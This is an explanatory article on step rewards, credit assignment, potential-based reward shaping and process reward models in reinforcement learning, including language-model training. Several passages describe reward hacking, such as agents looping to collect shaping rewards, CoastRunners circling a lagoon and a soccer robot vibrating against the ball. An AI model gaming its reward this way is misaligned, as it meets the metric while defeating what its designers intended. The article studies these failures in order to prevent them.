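# Rewarding each action in reinforcement learning

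## What is a step reward, and how does an agent learn from it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error rather than by being shown the right actions. After the agent acts, it receives a number that rates the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play backgammon, Atari games and Go, and more recently to train language models, the neural networks behind chatbots.

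A reinforcement learning agent learns from numbers called rewards, and designers choose when it receives them. A chess program can get +1 for a win and 0 for every move before it. This is an *outcome reward*, a single score for the final result. A robot learning to walk can get a small reward at every instant, in proportion to how fast it moves forward. These are *step rewards*, which score each action at or soon after the moment the robot takes it. A *step* is any unit of behaviour that gets its own score, such as a move in a game, a line of reasoning or a call to a software tool.

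### The basic quantities

At time $t$ the agent is in a *state* $s_t$, which is the information it can act on, such as the position on a chessboard or, for a language model, all the text so far. It picks an *action* $a_t$ according to its *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes it. The environment, which is everything outside the agent's control, then produces a *reward* $r_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and a new state $s_{t+1}$. One complete attempt at the task, from first action to last, is called a *rollout*, or an *episode* in older books.

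What the agent learns to maximize is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about 39% of the same reward on the next step. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, and the agent is called myopic. At $\gamma = 1$, later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

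Nobody knows the return in advance, so the theory works with expectations. The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it goes on following its policy. An action has a value too, which is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows its policy afterwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,]$$

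The difference between them is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

### Reward, value and credit

An action's reward, its value, and the credit it deserves for the result are different quantities. Suppose a chess program gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and from some position it wins 60% of its games. A queen sacrifice would raise that to 90%. The sacrifice earns a reward of 0, like every other move before checkmate. Its value is 0.9, and its advantage, which measures the credit it deserves, is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Now suppose the program is so far ahead that any sensible move wins 95% of the time. Each of those moves has a value of 0.95, higher than the sacrifice, but deserves little credit for the win because any other sensible move would have done as well.

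*Credit assignment* is the work of finding out which actions caused a good or bad result. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem in language models, defines credit as a comparison. Start from one and the same state, take the actual action $a$ in one branch and some reference action $a'$ in the other, let everything afterwards follow the same rules, and subtract:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{rollout with } a) - R(\text{rollout with } a')\big]$$

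If the reference action comes from the policy, $\Delta$ is the advantage. A different reference gives a different value. For example, the queen sacrifice gets a credit of 0.05 rather than 0.3 when compared with a second-best move that wins 85% of the time. A claim about an action's credit therefore means little unless it specifies the reference action.

### Learning after every action

Temporal-difference learning adjusts estimates of value while the rollout is still going on. After each action it applies the rule

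$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which combines the reward just received with the current estimate for the state the agent has just reached.

Suppose an agent walks through a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D, one cell at a time, and gets a reward of 1 on leaving D. All value estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discount. In the first episode, the moves out of A, B and C change nothing, because the reward and the next cell's estimate are both 0. The move out of D raises its estimate to $V(D) = 0 + 0.5\,(1 + 0 - 0) = 0.5$. In the second episode, the agent steps from C into D, whose estimate is now 0.5, so $V(C)$ rises to 0.25. B's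 estimate first rises in the third episode and A's in the fourth.

| After episode | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

The correct value is 1 for every cell, but after four episodes the estimate for A has barely risen. The effect of the reward travels back one cell per episode, so in a corridor of a hundred cells the estimate for the first cell would not change until the hundredth episode.

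Now add a step reward of 0.1 for each of the moves from A to B, B to C and C to D. After a single episode A, B and C all stand at 0.05 and D at 0.5. All four estimates have moved at once, which is the basic case for rewarding each action. (Adding rewards to guide learning goes by the name of *reward shaping*.)

The example exaggerates the benefit of step rewards a little, because much of the delay comes from the one-step rule. With a Monte Carlo update, the agent waits until the end of the episode and then moves every estimate towards the return it actually got. This would put all four cells at 0.5 after one episode without any step rewards, but the estimates would be noisier, since each would depend on everything that happened later in that episode. The step rewards have also changed the true values, which are now 1.3 for A, 1.2 for B, 1.1 for C and 1 for D. The cell furthest from the exit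 has become the most valuable, which does no harm in a corridor where the agent can only walk forward.

An agent can act on its value estimates by preferring actions that lead to highly valued states. An algorithm can also use the bracketed term in the update rule directly to make the action the agent took more or less likely. This works because, if the value estimates are right, the term equals that action's advantage on average.

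### Learning from whole rollouts

Training for language models mostly waits for the end, and it adjusts the policy directly. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The simplest method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and moves the network's weights $\theta$ along the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; R(\tau)\Big], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J$$

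$J$ is the expected return, and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the rollout $\tau$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in weights that would make the action $a_t$ more likely in the state $s_t$. Training therefore makes every action in the rollout more likely, in proportion to the rollout's total reward.

In practice, algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward, so that a rollout counts as good only if it does better than expected. This makes the update much less noisy without changing its average direction. The natural baseline is the value of the state. PPO (proximal policy optimization), for years the standard algorithm for language models, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate this value. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The critic is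 also hard to train well when only the last token gets a score.

The alternative in *DeepSeekMath* is GRPO, group relative policy optimization. For each question the current policy writes a group of $G$ answers, these receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

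The index $t$, which picks out a token within answer $i$, appears only on the left side of the equation, so every token of an answer gets the same advantage.

These advantages then go into the objective that training maximizes. Token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_{i,t},\ \bar\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_{i,t}\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the token's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that generated it, and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The clipping removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in one update, and the last term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The objective averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group, so each token in an answer ten times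 as long has a tenth of the weight. With 64 answers to each question, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems) and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school problems). Some later work changes the details; *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

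Suppose four rollouts of a coding agent on the same task score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so uniform credit gives every action in the successful rollout an advantage of +1.73 and every action in the failures −0.58. Suppose also that in the successful rollout the agent read the same file six times before fixing the bug, while in one of the failures it found the bug immediately but broke the fix with a mistake in its last command. The update makes all six readings more likely and the correct diagnosis less likely.

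Over many rollouts, such errors tend to cancel. Pointless re-reading turns up in failures as well as in successes, so its updates average close to zero, while a sound diagnosis turns up more often in successes. Uniform credit therefore points roughly the right way on average, but it can take many rollouts for that average to emerge. More rollouts don't help if they all score alike. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that every advantage in the group is then zero, so GRPO learns nothing from a task that the agent always fails.

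Step scores can enter the same machinery in more than one way. *DeepSeekMath* also tries a version in which a *process reward model*, a network trained to score intermediate steps, grades each line of reasoning. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and all later ones, so an early step still answers for what follows it. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that operate software through its graphical interface, keeps the outcome term and adds a second one:

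$$A_{i,t} = \hat A_i^{\text{out}} + \alpha\, \hat A_{i,t}^{\text{pr}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a weight, no longer a learning rate, and $\hat A_{i,t}^{\text{pr}}$ is the step's own score, standardized over all steps in the group. The formula does not add up the scores of later steps, so only the outcome term is sure to reflect a step's consequences. The two designs therefore reinforce different things, although both use "step rewards".

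### Long rollouts

*DeepSeekMath* capped its answers at 1,024 tokens. Rollouts have since grown by a factor of ten to a thousand, according to figures Zhang has gathered. In the table, a *turn* is one output from a language-model agent and the environment's response to it.

| Task | Turns | Tokens per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
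| Simulated household and shopping tasks (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

The newest systems train agents over more turns. *T1* (2026) trains a command-line agent whose longest tasks take 300 or more tool calls. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents over more than 75 turns, and finds that extending the usual training method to more turns without other changes is inefficient, because an agent early in training makes poor use of long, resource-intensive rollouts.

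Longer tasks make credit assignment harder because a single reward has to cover more decisions. In Zhang's example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 means that dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. It is less clear how much harder the problem gets with length. Zhang at one point puts the signal for each action in a 100-turn task at roughly a hundred times worse than in a single-turn one, but elsewhere states that no multiplier depending on length alone holds in general. The second statement is safer, since the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions in a rollout vary together. Outcome rewards still work at this length in *T1*, whose agent learns only from whether the finished task passes its checks, although the training does bring back the critic that GRPO had dropped.

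Agents pose difficulties that long mathematical proofs do not. Most of their actions are routine, and a few decide the result. Whether a search query was a good idea often depends on what it returns. The main difficulty is restoring an earlier state. Zhang shows that restoring the exact state before an action, trying an alternative and comparing the results gives an unbiased, direct measure of the action's credit. For a chain of reasoning, feeding the text so far back into the model comes close to restoring that state. For an agent on the web, pages change, requests fail, and the conversation record does not contain the server's state.

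Without such reruns, a log may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a toy case in which a hidden coin decides which of two actions the agent takes, and the reward is always 1. In one possible world, the first action would succeed whichever way the coin fell, while the second succeeds only when the coin selects it. In another, the two actions are swapped. Both worlds produce identical logs, but the first action is better than the second by half a point on average in one world and worse by the same amount in the other.

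Researchers have proposed many substitutes. The survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, and 56 of them propose new ways of assigning credit. Some methods sample new continuations from the middle of a rollout and count how many succeed, while others train a critic by temporal differences. Others use a language model to judge each step or to estimate what would have happened without it. Zhang treats critics, judges and imagined alternatives as predictions of credit that should be checked against actual reruns where possible. That view seems right, and it applies to most of the step rewards that language-model agents learn from.

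### Three speeds of adjustment

An agent can adjust to feedback at several speeds. The fastest is within an episode, as in the corridor, where the agent updated its estimates after every move, in time to affect the next one. Language models rarely learn this way. Their weights usually stay fixed during a rollout, so although the agent may read an error message and try something else, a step reward changes the policy only after the rollout ends.

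The agent learns from step rewards between training batches. In GRPO, the current policy generates groups of answers, training uses their rewards to update its weights, and the updated policy generates the next batch. A score for a single action therefore affects later rollouts by making similar actions more or less common.

In the slowest loop, designers look at what the agent has learned and change the reward to correct behavior they don't want. Part of this can be automated. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that retrains the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% older data, because a model that could grade the old policy's answers may not be able to grade the new one's.

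At all three speeds, the algorithm increases the rewards the agent actually receives, and nothing in the formulas represents the *intended objective*, which is what the designers want done. Even in the corridor, the agent can get more reward without doing what they want. If walking backwards carries no penalty, it can collect its 0.1 for the move from A to B again and again. With no discount and no time limit, going round once more before leaving always increases its total reward. Similarly, a chess program that gets points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want is usually called *reward hacking*. An outcome reward can be wrong too, but it requires the designers to make only one judgement about one result. For step rewards, they have to make many judgements about what counts as progress, and the agent maximizes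 the sum of those rewards even if doing so doesn't accomplish the task.

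## When does an extra reward for each step leave the goal unchanged?

In the best-known failure of reward shaping, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, as described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the way back.

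*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such failures, includes a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball. It learned to reach the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible. In a third case, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

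### Why going in circles pays

Take a path on which each step towards the goal earns 1 point, a step back earns nothing, and arriving earns a further 10. The discount factor is 0.99. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns a point on every second move:

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{0.0199} \approx 50$$

If the agent starts ten steps from the goal and walks straight there, it earns about 9.6 for its steps and 9.1 for arriving, for a total of 18.7. Even one step from the goal, finishing earns only 11, while turning back and starting the loop earns 49.7, so the best policy for this reward never reaches the goal.

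A reward of 49 or more for arriving would fix this path, but the reward needed depends on the discount. With a discount of 0.999 the loop is worth 500, and with no discount its value has no limit. The same loop appears when a person praises every good move and ignores the bad ones.

The more reliable fix is to subtract as much reward for moving away from the goal as the agent gets for moving closer. In an example from Klassen, the agent loses 1 point per move and gets 100 for reaching the goal, with no discount. Adding 3 points for every move in the right direction makes a forward move worth 2 and a backward move worth −1, so the agent gains a point on each round trip. If backward moves also lose an extra 3 points, a round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the added rewards.

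### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this repair general. Attach to every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. For each move from $s$ to $s'$, add to the ordinary reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem is that this extra reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, however bad the guesses in $\Phi$ are.

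To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over a rollout that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \cdots = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last remain. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ goes to zero as $N$ grows, provided the discount is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot influence because it depends only on the starting state.

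The same sum applies from any state $s$ onwards, whatever action the agent takes first:

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s)$$

Primes mark the values with shaping. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the actions keep their order and their advantages. Klassen adds that these equations hold for every policy, not only the best one. A policy that scores one point below the best with shaping therefore also scores one point below it without shaping.

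Now the agent can try the two-step loop again. Going from $s$ to $s'$ and back earns

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s) - \Phi(s')\big] = (\gamma^2-1)\,\Phi(s)$$

The total extra reward for a round trip from $s$, after discounting, is never positive when $\Phi(s)$ is not negative. With a discount factor of 0.99 and potentials of 4 and 5, the step forward adds 0.95, the step back subtracts 1.04, and the discounted total is about -0.08.

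Potentials can also be negative, for instance if the designer uses minus the distance to the goal. An agent then gains about 0.2 extra reward from a round trip that starts at a state with potential −10. If it loops forever, it collects a total of 10. But an agent that walks to a goal with potential 0 also collects 10, so looping gives no advantage. The theorem works because the total extra reward is the same for every route, whether or not loops lose points.

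### What the theorem rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an extra reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, and cannot be written as $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, then there are some transition probabilities and task rewards for which adding it changes the best policy.

Without a discount, an extra reward is a difference of potentials exactly when it adds up to the same total along every route between the same two states. If it isn't, two such routes have different totals, say 5 and 3. In a task where the real rewards favor the second route by 1 point, adding the extra reward makes the first route the better choice.

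The converse limits what a designer can guarantee without knowing the task, but other bonuses can still be harmless in some tasks. On the path above, a bonus of 0.1 per forward step makes the loop worth only 5, so the agent does better by going to the goal for 10. The designer has to know values such as the discount to rely on this, because at a discount of 0.999 the same bonus makes the loop worth 50.

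*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives another exception. If the transition probabilities are known and the task never ends, a bonus is harmless when its expected size is the same for every action in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies of a given task. Designers who know their task well therefore have more safe bonuses than the 1999 formula covers, but they need to check each one separately.

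### What shaping can add

If shaping leaves the ranking of actions alone, it can help only by changing how quickly the agent discovers that ranking. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out exactly how this happens in Q-learning. In this method the agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, one for each action in each state, and after each move shifts one entry by a fraction of the error

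$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Wiewiora compares two learners. One starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the extra reward $F$. The other starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives no extra reward. Both go through the same experiences. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the total change so far in an entry of the table. It starts at 0 for both learners. Assume that it has been the same for both up to some point. At the next move, the error of the learner with shaping is

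$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q_0(s',a') + \Delta(s',a')\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Delta(s,a)$$

and the error of the other learner is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q_0(s',a') + \Phi(s') + \Delta(s',a')\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Phi(s) - \Delta(s,a)$$

The potential $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action $a'$, so it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. The changes therefore stay equal after this move and, by induction, after every move. The two tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between a state's entries. With these rules, both learners choose each action with the same probability throughout training.

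Potential-based shaping therefore gives such a learner a first guess, which experience then overwrites. For tasks with separate, countable states, Wiewiora advises skipping the extra rewards and writing the potential into the table of estimates before training. A bad guess can greatly slow learning. If the estimates start below their true values, the time to find a goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start above their true values and the environment has no randomness, that time grows only polynomially, because the agent favors actions it has not yet tried.

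The ideal guess is the value of each state under the best policy, $V^*(s)$. The shaped reward is then $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, which on average equals the action's advantage. The best actions have an average shaped reward of 0 and all others have less, so the agent only needs to consider its next reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier robotics work that used this property to train with a discount factor of 0, but needed a higher one when the value function was too inaccurate.

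A designer who knew $V^*$ would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate. In one test task from the 1999 paper, as Klassen presents it, the agent crosses a grid, loses 1 point per move, and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. The potential is minus the estimated number of moves left, which is the remaining distance divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rises with each flag. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that potentials like these, built from distances and subgoals, can cut learning time substantially.

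### Tasks that end

Most tasks end after a finite number of steps, so the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ in the telescoping sum does not shrink to zero. Grześ shows how this can change which goal the agent prefers, using a state of potential 0 from which the agent can enter either of two goals. The first goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives $1000\gamma$ for entering the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the first goal whenever the discount factor is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though that goal's original reward is 0.

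Counting the potential as 0 wherever a rollout stops fixes the problem. The extra reward on the last move then cancels whatever potential the agent has built up, and the total extra reward is again $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every rollout. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the extra reward on the last move, but this only moves the problem one step back, to the states just before the goals, whose potentials can differ in the same way.

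The rule covers rollouts that stop because they reach a step limit. A state that ends such a rollout has a potential of 0 there but can keep its usual potential in other rollouts, because the guarantee extends, under mild conditions, to potentials that change over time. The same leftover term can mislead several agents at once. In a two-player game with possible outcomes of +10, +9 and −10, Grześ shows that a large potential on the −10 outcome creates a new equilibrium in which both players receive −10.

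Adding a constant bonus to every step can change the goal if the task can end. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding $c$ to every reward is the same as giving all states the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$. In an endless task, this leaves the goal unchanged. In a task that can end, the potential has to drop to 0 at the end, but a constant bonus leaves out that correction, so a positive bonus favors long rollouts and a negative one favors short ones.

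Setting the potential to zero at the end also limits what potential-based step rewards can do in language model training. GRPO compares answers to the same question, which all start from the same state. Adding the step rewards to each answer's total changes every total by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, which subtracting the group's average removes. If a method credits each action only with the rewards that come after it, the step rewards change that credit by $-\Phi(s_t)$, which only acts as another baseline, like the one a critic provides.

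### When training stops early

The theorem compares policies but doesn't cover how long an agent takes to find the best one. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. With a limited training budget, though, the agent may stop training before it finds that policy.

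Müller and Kudenko show that even a perfect potential can fail. They trained a Q-learning agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the optimal values as potentials. When all its value estimates started at 0, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took longer to settle. When they started at 1 or at −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps.

With a perfect potential, the best action in each state earns a shaped reward of 0 and every other action earns less. If the estimates start at 1, trying an action lowers its estimate, so the agent tries every action, often several times. If they start at −1, trying a mediocre action can raise its estimate above those of the untried actions, and the agent keeps repeating it. In general, the first try of an action raises its estimate only if the shaped reward is larger than $(1-\gamma)$ times the initial estimate.

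Discounting can also cause a problem by making the extra reward for progress negative. Suppose a state has potential 200 and the discount factor is 0.99. A step to a state with potential 201 earns $0.99 \times 201 - 200 = -1.01$. A step back to 199 earns −2.99, so moving forward is still the better choice. But an agent whose estimates start at 0 will rate both steps below an action it has never tried. The extra reward is positive only if the potential rises by more than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$, which is about 2 here.

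Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift all potentials by a constant, except at the end of a rollout, so that the extra rewards match the agent's initial estimates and the task's usual reward. By the theorem, the shift does not change the best policy, but it made a large difference in training. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent reliably solved the task with only two of the shifts they tried. One of these was the shift they recommend based on their theory, and it gave the best policies.

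On the grid, with a penalty of 1 point per step, the recommended shift produced runs that either learned very fast or did not learn at all within the training budget. The shift makes the potentials large and negative. The theorem requires the potential to be 0 wherever a rollout stops, so stopping anywhere earns a large reward, even when the agent has just run out of time. As a result, some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier rollout had reached its step limit, though with enough training they would eventually find the goal.

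Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. Wiewiora's proof covers tables, where each entry changes only when the agent visits it, and he left continuous states as an open question. In a network, each update also changes the estimates for states the agent has never seen, so a designer cannot fix their starting values. The network may also be unable to represent the best policy, or training may end with a worse one. The theorem is still correct about the reward in these cases, but it doesn't determine the behavior that training produces.

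### A test on a running robot

Jeon and colleagues tested how well the guarantee holds in a realistic setting. They trained a network controlling ten leg joints to make a simulated MIT Humanoid run at commanded speeds and turning rates. All versions had the same baseline rewards for following these commands, moving smoothly, saving effort and not falling. The researchers added three common shaping terms to these rewards, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 m and regular leg positions.

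One version received these terms directly as reward, so being upright earned reward at every moment. A second used them as potentials and earned reward only when the terms improved. A third had no shaping. Jeon and colleagues trained each version ten times and compared the versions on the baseline rewards alone.

| | No shaping | Direct | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline reward at the end | In between | Slightly lowest | Slightly highest |
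| Variance between runs | 2.025 | 1.905 | 0.946 |

Jeon and colleagues found that potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster, although earlier studies on grids and other simple systems had reported large gains. Its main benefit was that it was easier to tune. When they varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potential-based versions performed about equally well across the range. When the terms were instead added directly to the reward with large weights, the agent gave up baseline reward to satisfy them. The reward for staying upright was the most harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

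The experiment does not test the theorem in its strict form. Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the discount in the shaping formula, so they paid $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ while the learning algorithm still used a discount factor of 0.99. The cost of this change is easy to calculate:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping. The rest is a direct reward for being in the new state, at a hundredth of its full size. This extra reward is probably too small to explain much of the result, but it could in principle change the best policy.

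Shaping also changed the robot's behavior in ways that barely affected the baseline reward. Without shaping, the robot often ran with its legs turned inward, perhaps because this helped it avoid falling early in training, and it often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping removed this gait. So even shaping that leaves the best policy almost unchanged can change which policy training finds, in this case for the better.

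### Why designers still use other kinds of shaping

Jeon and colleagues note that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics use direct shaping. One good reason is that designers often want to change the best policy. Their first version of the reward rarely includes everything they care about, and a term for posture or gait may be part of the task. With the direct height reward, the humanoid ran at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the 0.60 m target, compared with 0.639 m with the potential-based version. A direct reward is therefore the better choice when reaching the target height is part of the goal.

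A potential must also be a function of the state. A penalty for high torque or jerky commands depends on the action, and turning it into a potential would defeat its purpose, because the designer wants the robot to keep saving effort. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any particular learning speed, so a designer who uses the formula may still have to find a good potential and tune its scale and offset.

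Some designers instead keep their bonuses too small to outweigh the real goal. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, did this for a simulated soccer team at the RoboCup-98 competition. They bred programs by selection and mutation rather than training them by reinforcement learning, but they too needed to reward partial success. They gave credit for getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it out of one's own half, scoring goals and winning, and scaled these rewards so that each one outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Getting near the ball counted in thousandths of a point, while the difference between a win and a loss was 30 points.

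The score for getting near the ball also had a fixed maximum, so a player could not keep collecting it, as the robot that vibrated against the ball did. Once a team could score goals, the small bonuses hardly affected selection. The evolved team finished in the middle of the standings, behind 17 other teams. This approach requires knowing how large each score can become over a whole game, whereas the 1999 formula does not need that kind of knowledge about the task.

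Neither approach helps if the main reward is wrong. In the boat race, OpenAI's agent was trained on the game's score, which gave points for targets but none for progress around the course. The best policy for that score was to keep circling in the lagoon, and potential-based shaping would have preserved it. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based, which is fair if the underlying reward is for finishing the race.

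## How are a language model's intermediate steps scored?

On a grid, a designer can use the distance to the goal as a potential, but a half-finished proof has no such distance, so a person or another model has to judge each step. Most work on this uses a process reward model (PRM), which reads a problem and the steps so far and scores the latest step. Researchers train PRMs on steps labeled by people, by how often a model succeeds after the step, or by a language model acting as judge. A newer method scores each word without a PRM, by how likely a second model would have been to write it.

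*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides step labels into those that measure whether a step is correct and those that measure how likely the solution is to succeed after it. The two measures can disagree. A step that restates the question is correct but doesn't make success more likely, and an arithmetic error barely lowers the chance of success if the model usually catches it later.

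### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of step labels and outcome labels for language models. It used grade-school problems from GSM8K. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect, so a single judgement labeled a whole solution. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, leaving 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labeled steps.

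The main measure was trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain a mistake on the way. The best earlier figure was 14.0%, and the best new system reached 3.4% using a reward model trained only on final answers. The system trained with step labels reached 3.8%, but the uncertainty about what counts as a mistake is much larger than the difference between the two. A model that had never trained on human-written reasoning and learned only from whether its final answers were right did worse, with a trace error of 12.4%. Training the same model against the reward model trained on final answers reduced this to 5.5%.

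Uesato and colleagues found that this was because the outcome-trained reward model's scores, surprisingly, agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. They warn that this result may be specific to GSM8K, where solutions are short and a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from MATH. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea.

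Labeling is expensive, so the researchers mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of them. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the labelers, this selection made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient. Labelers stopped at the first mistake in each solution, which reduced the cost and avoided having to decide whether a valid deduction from a false step is correct.

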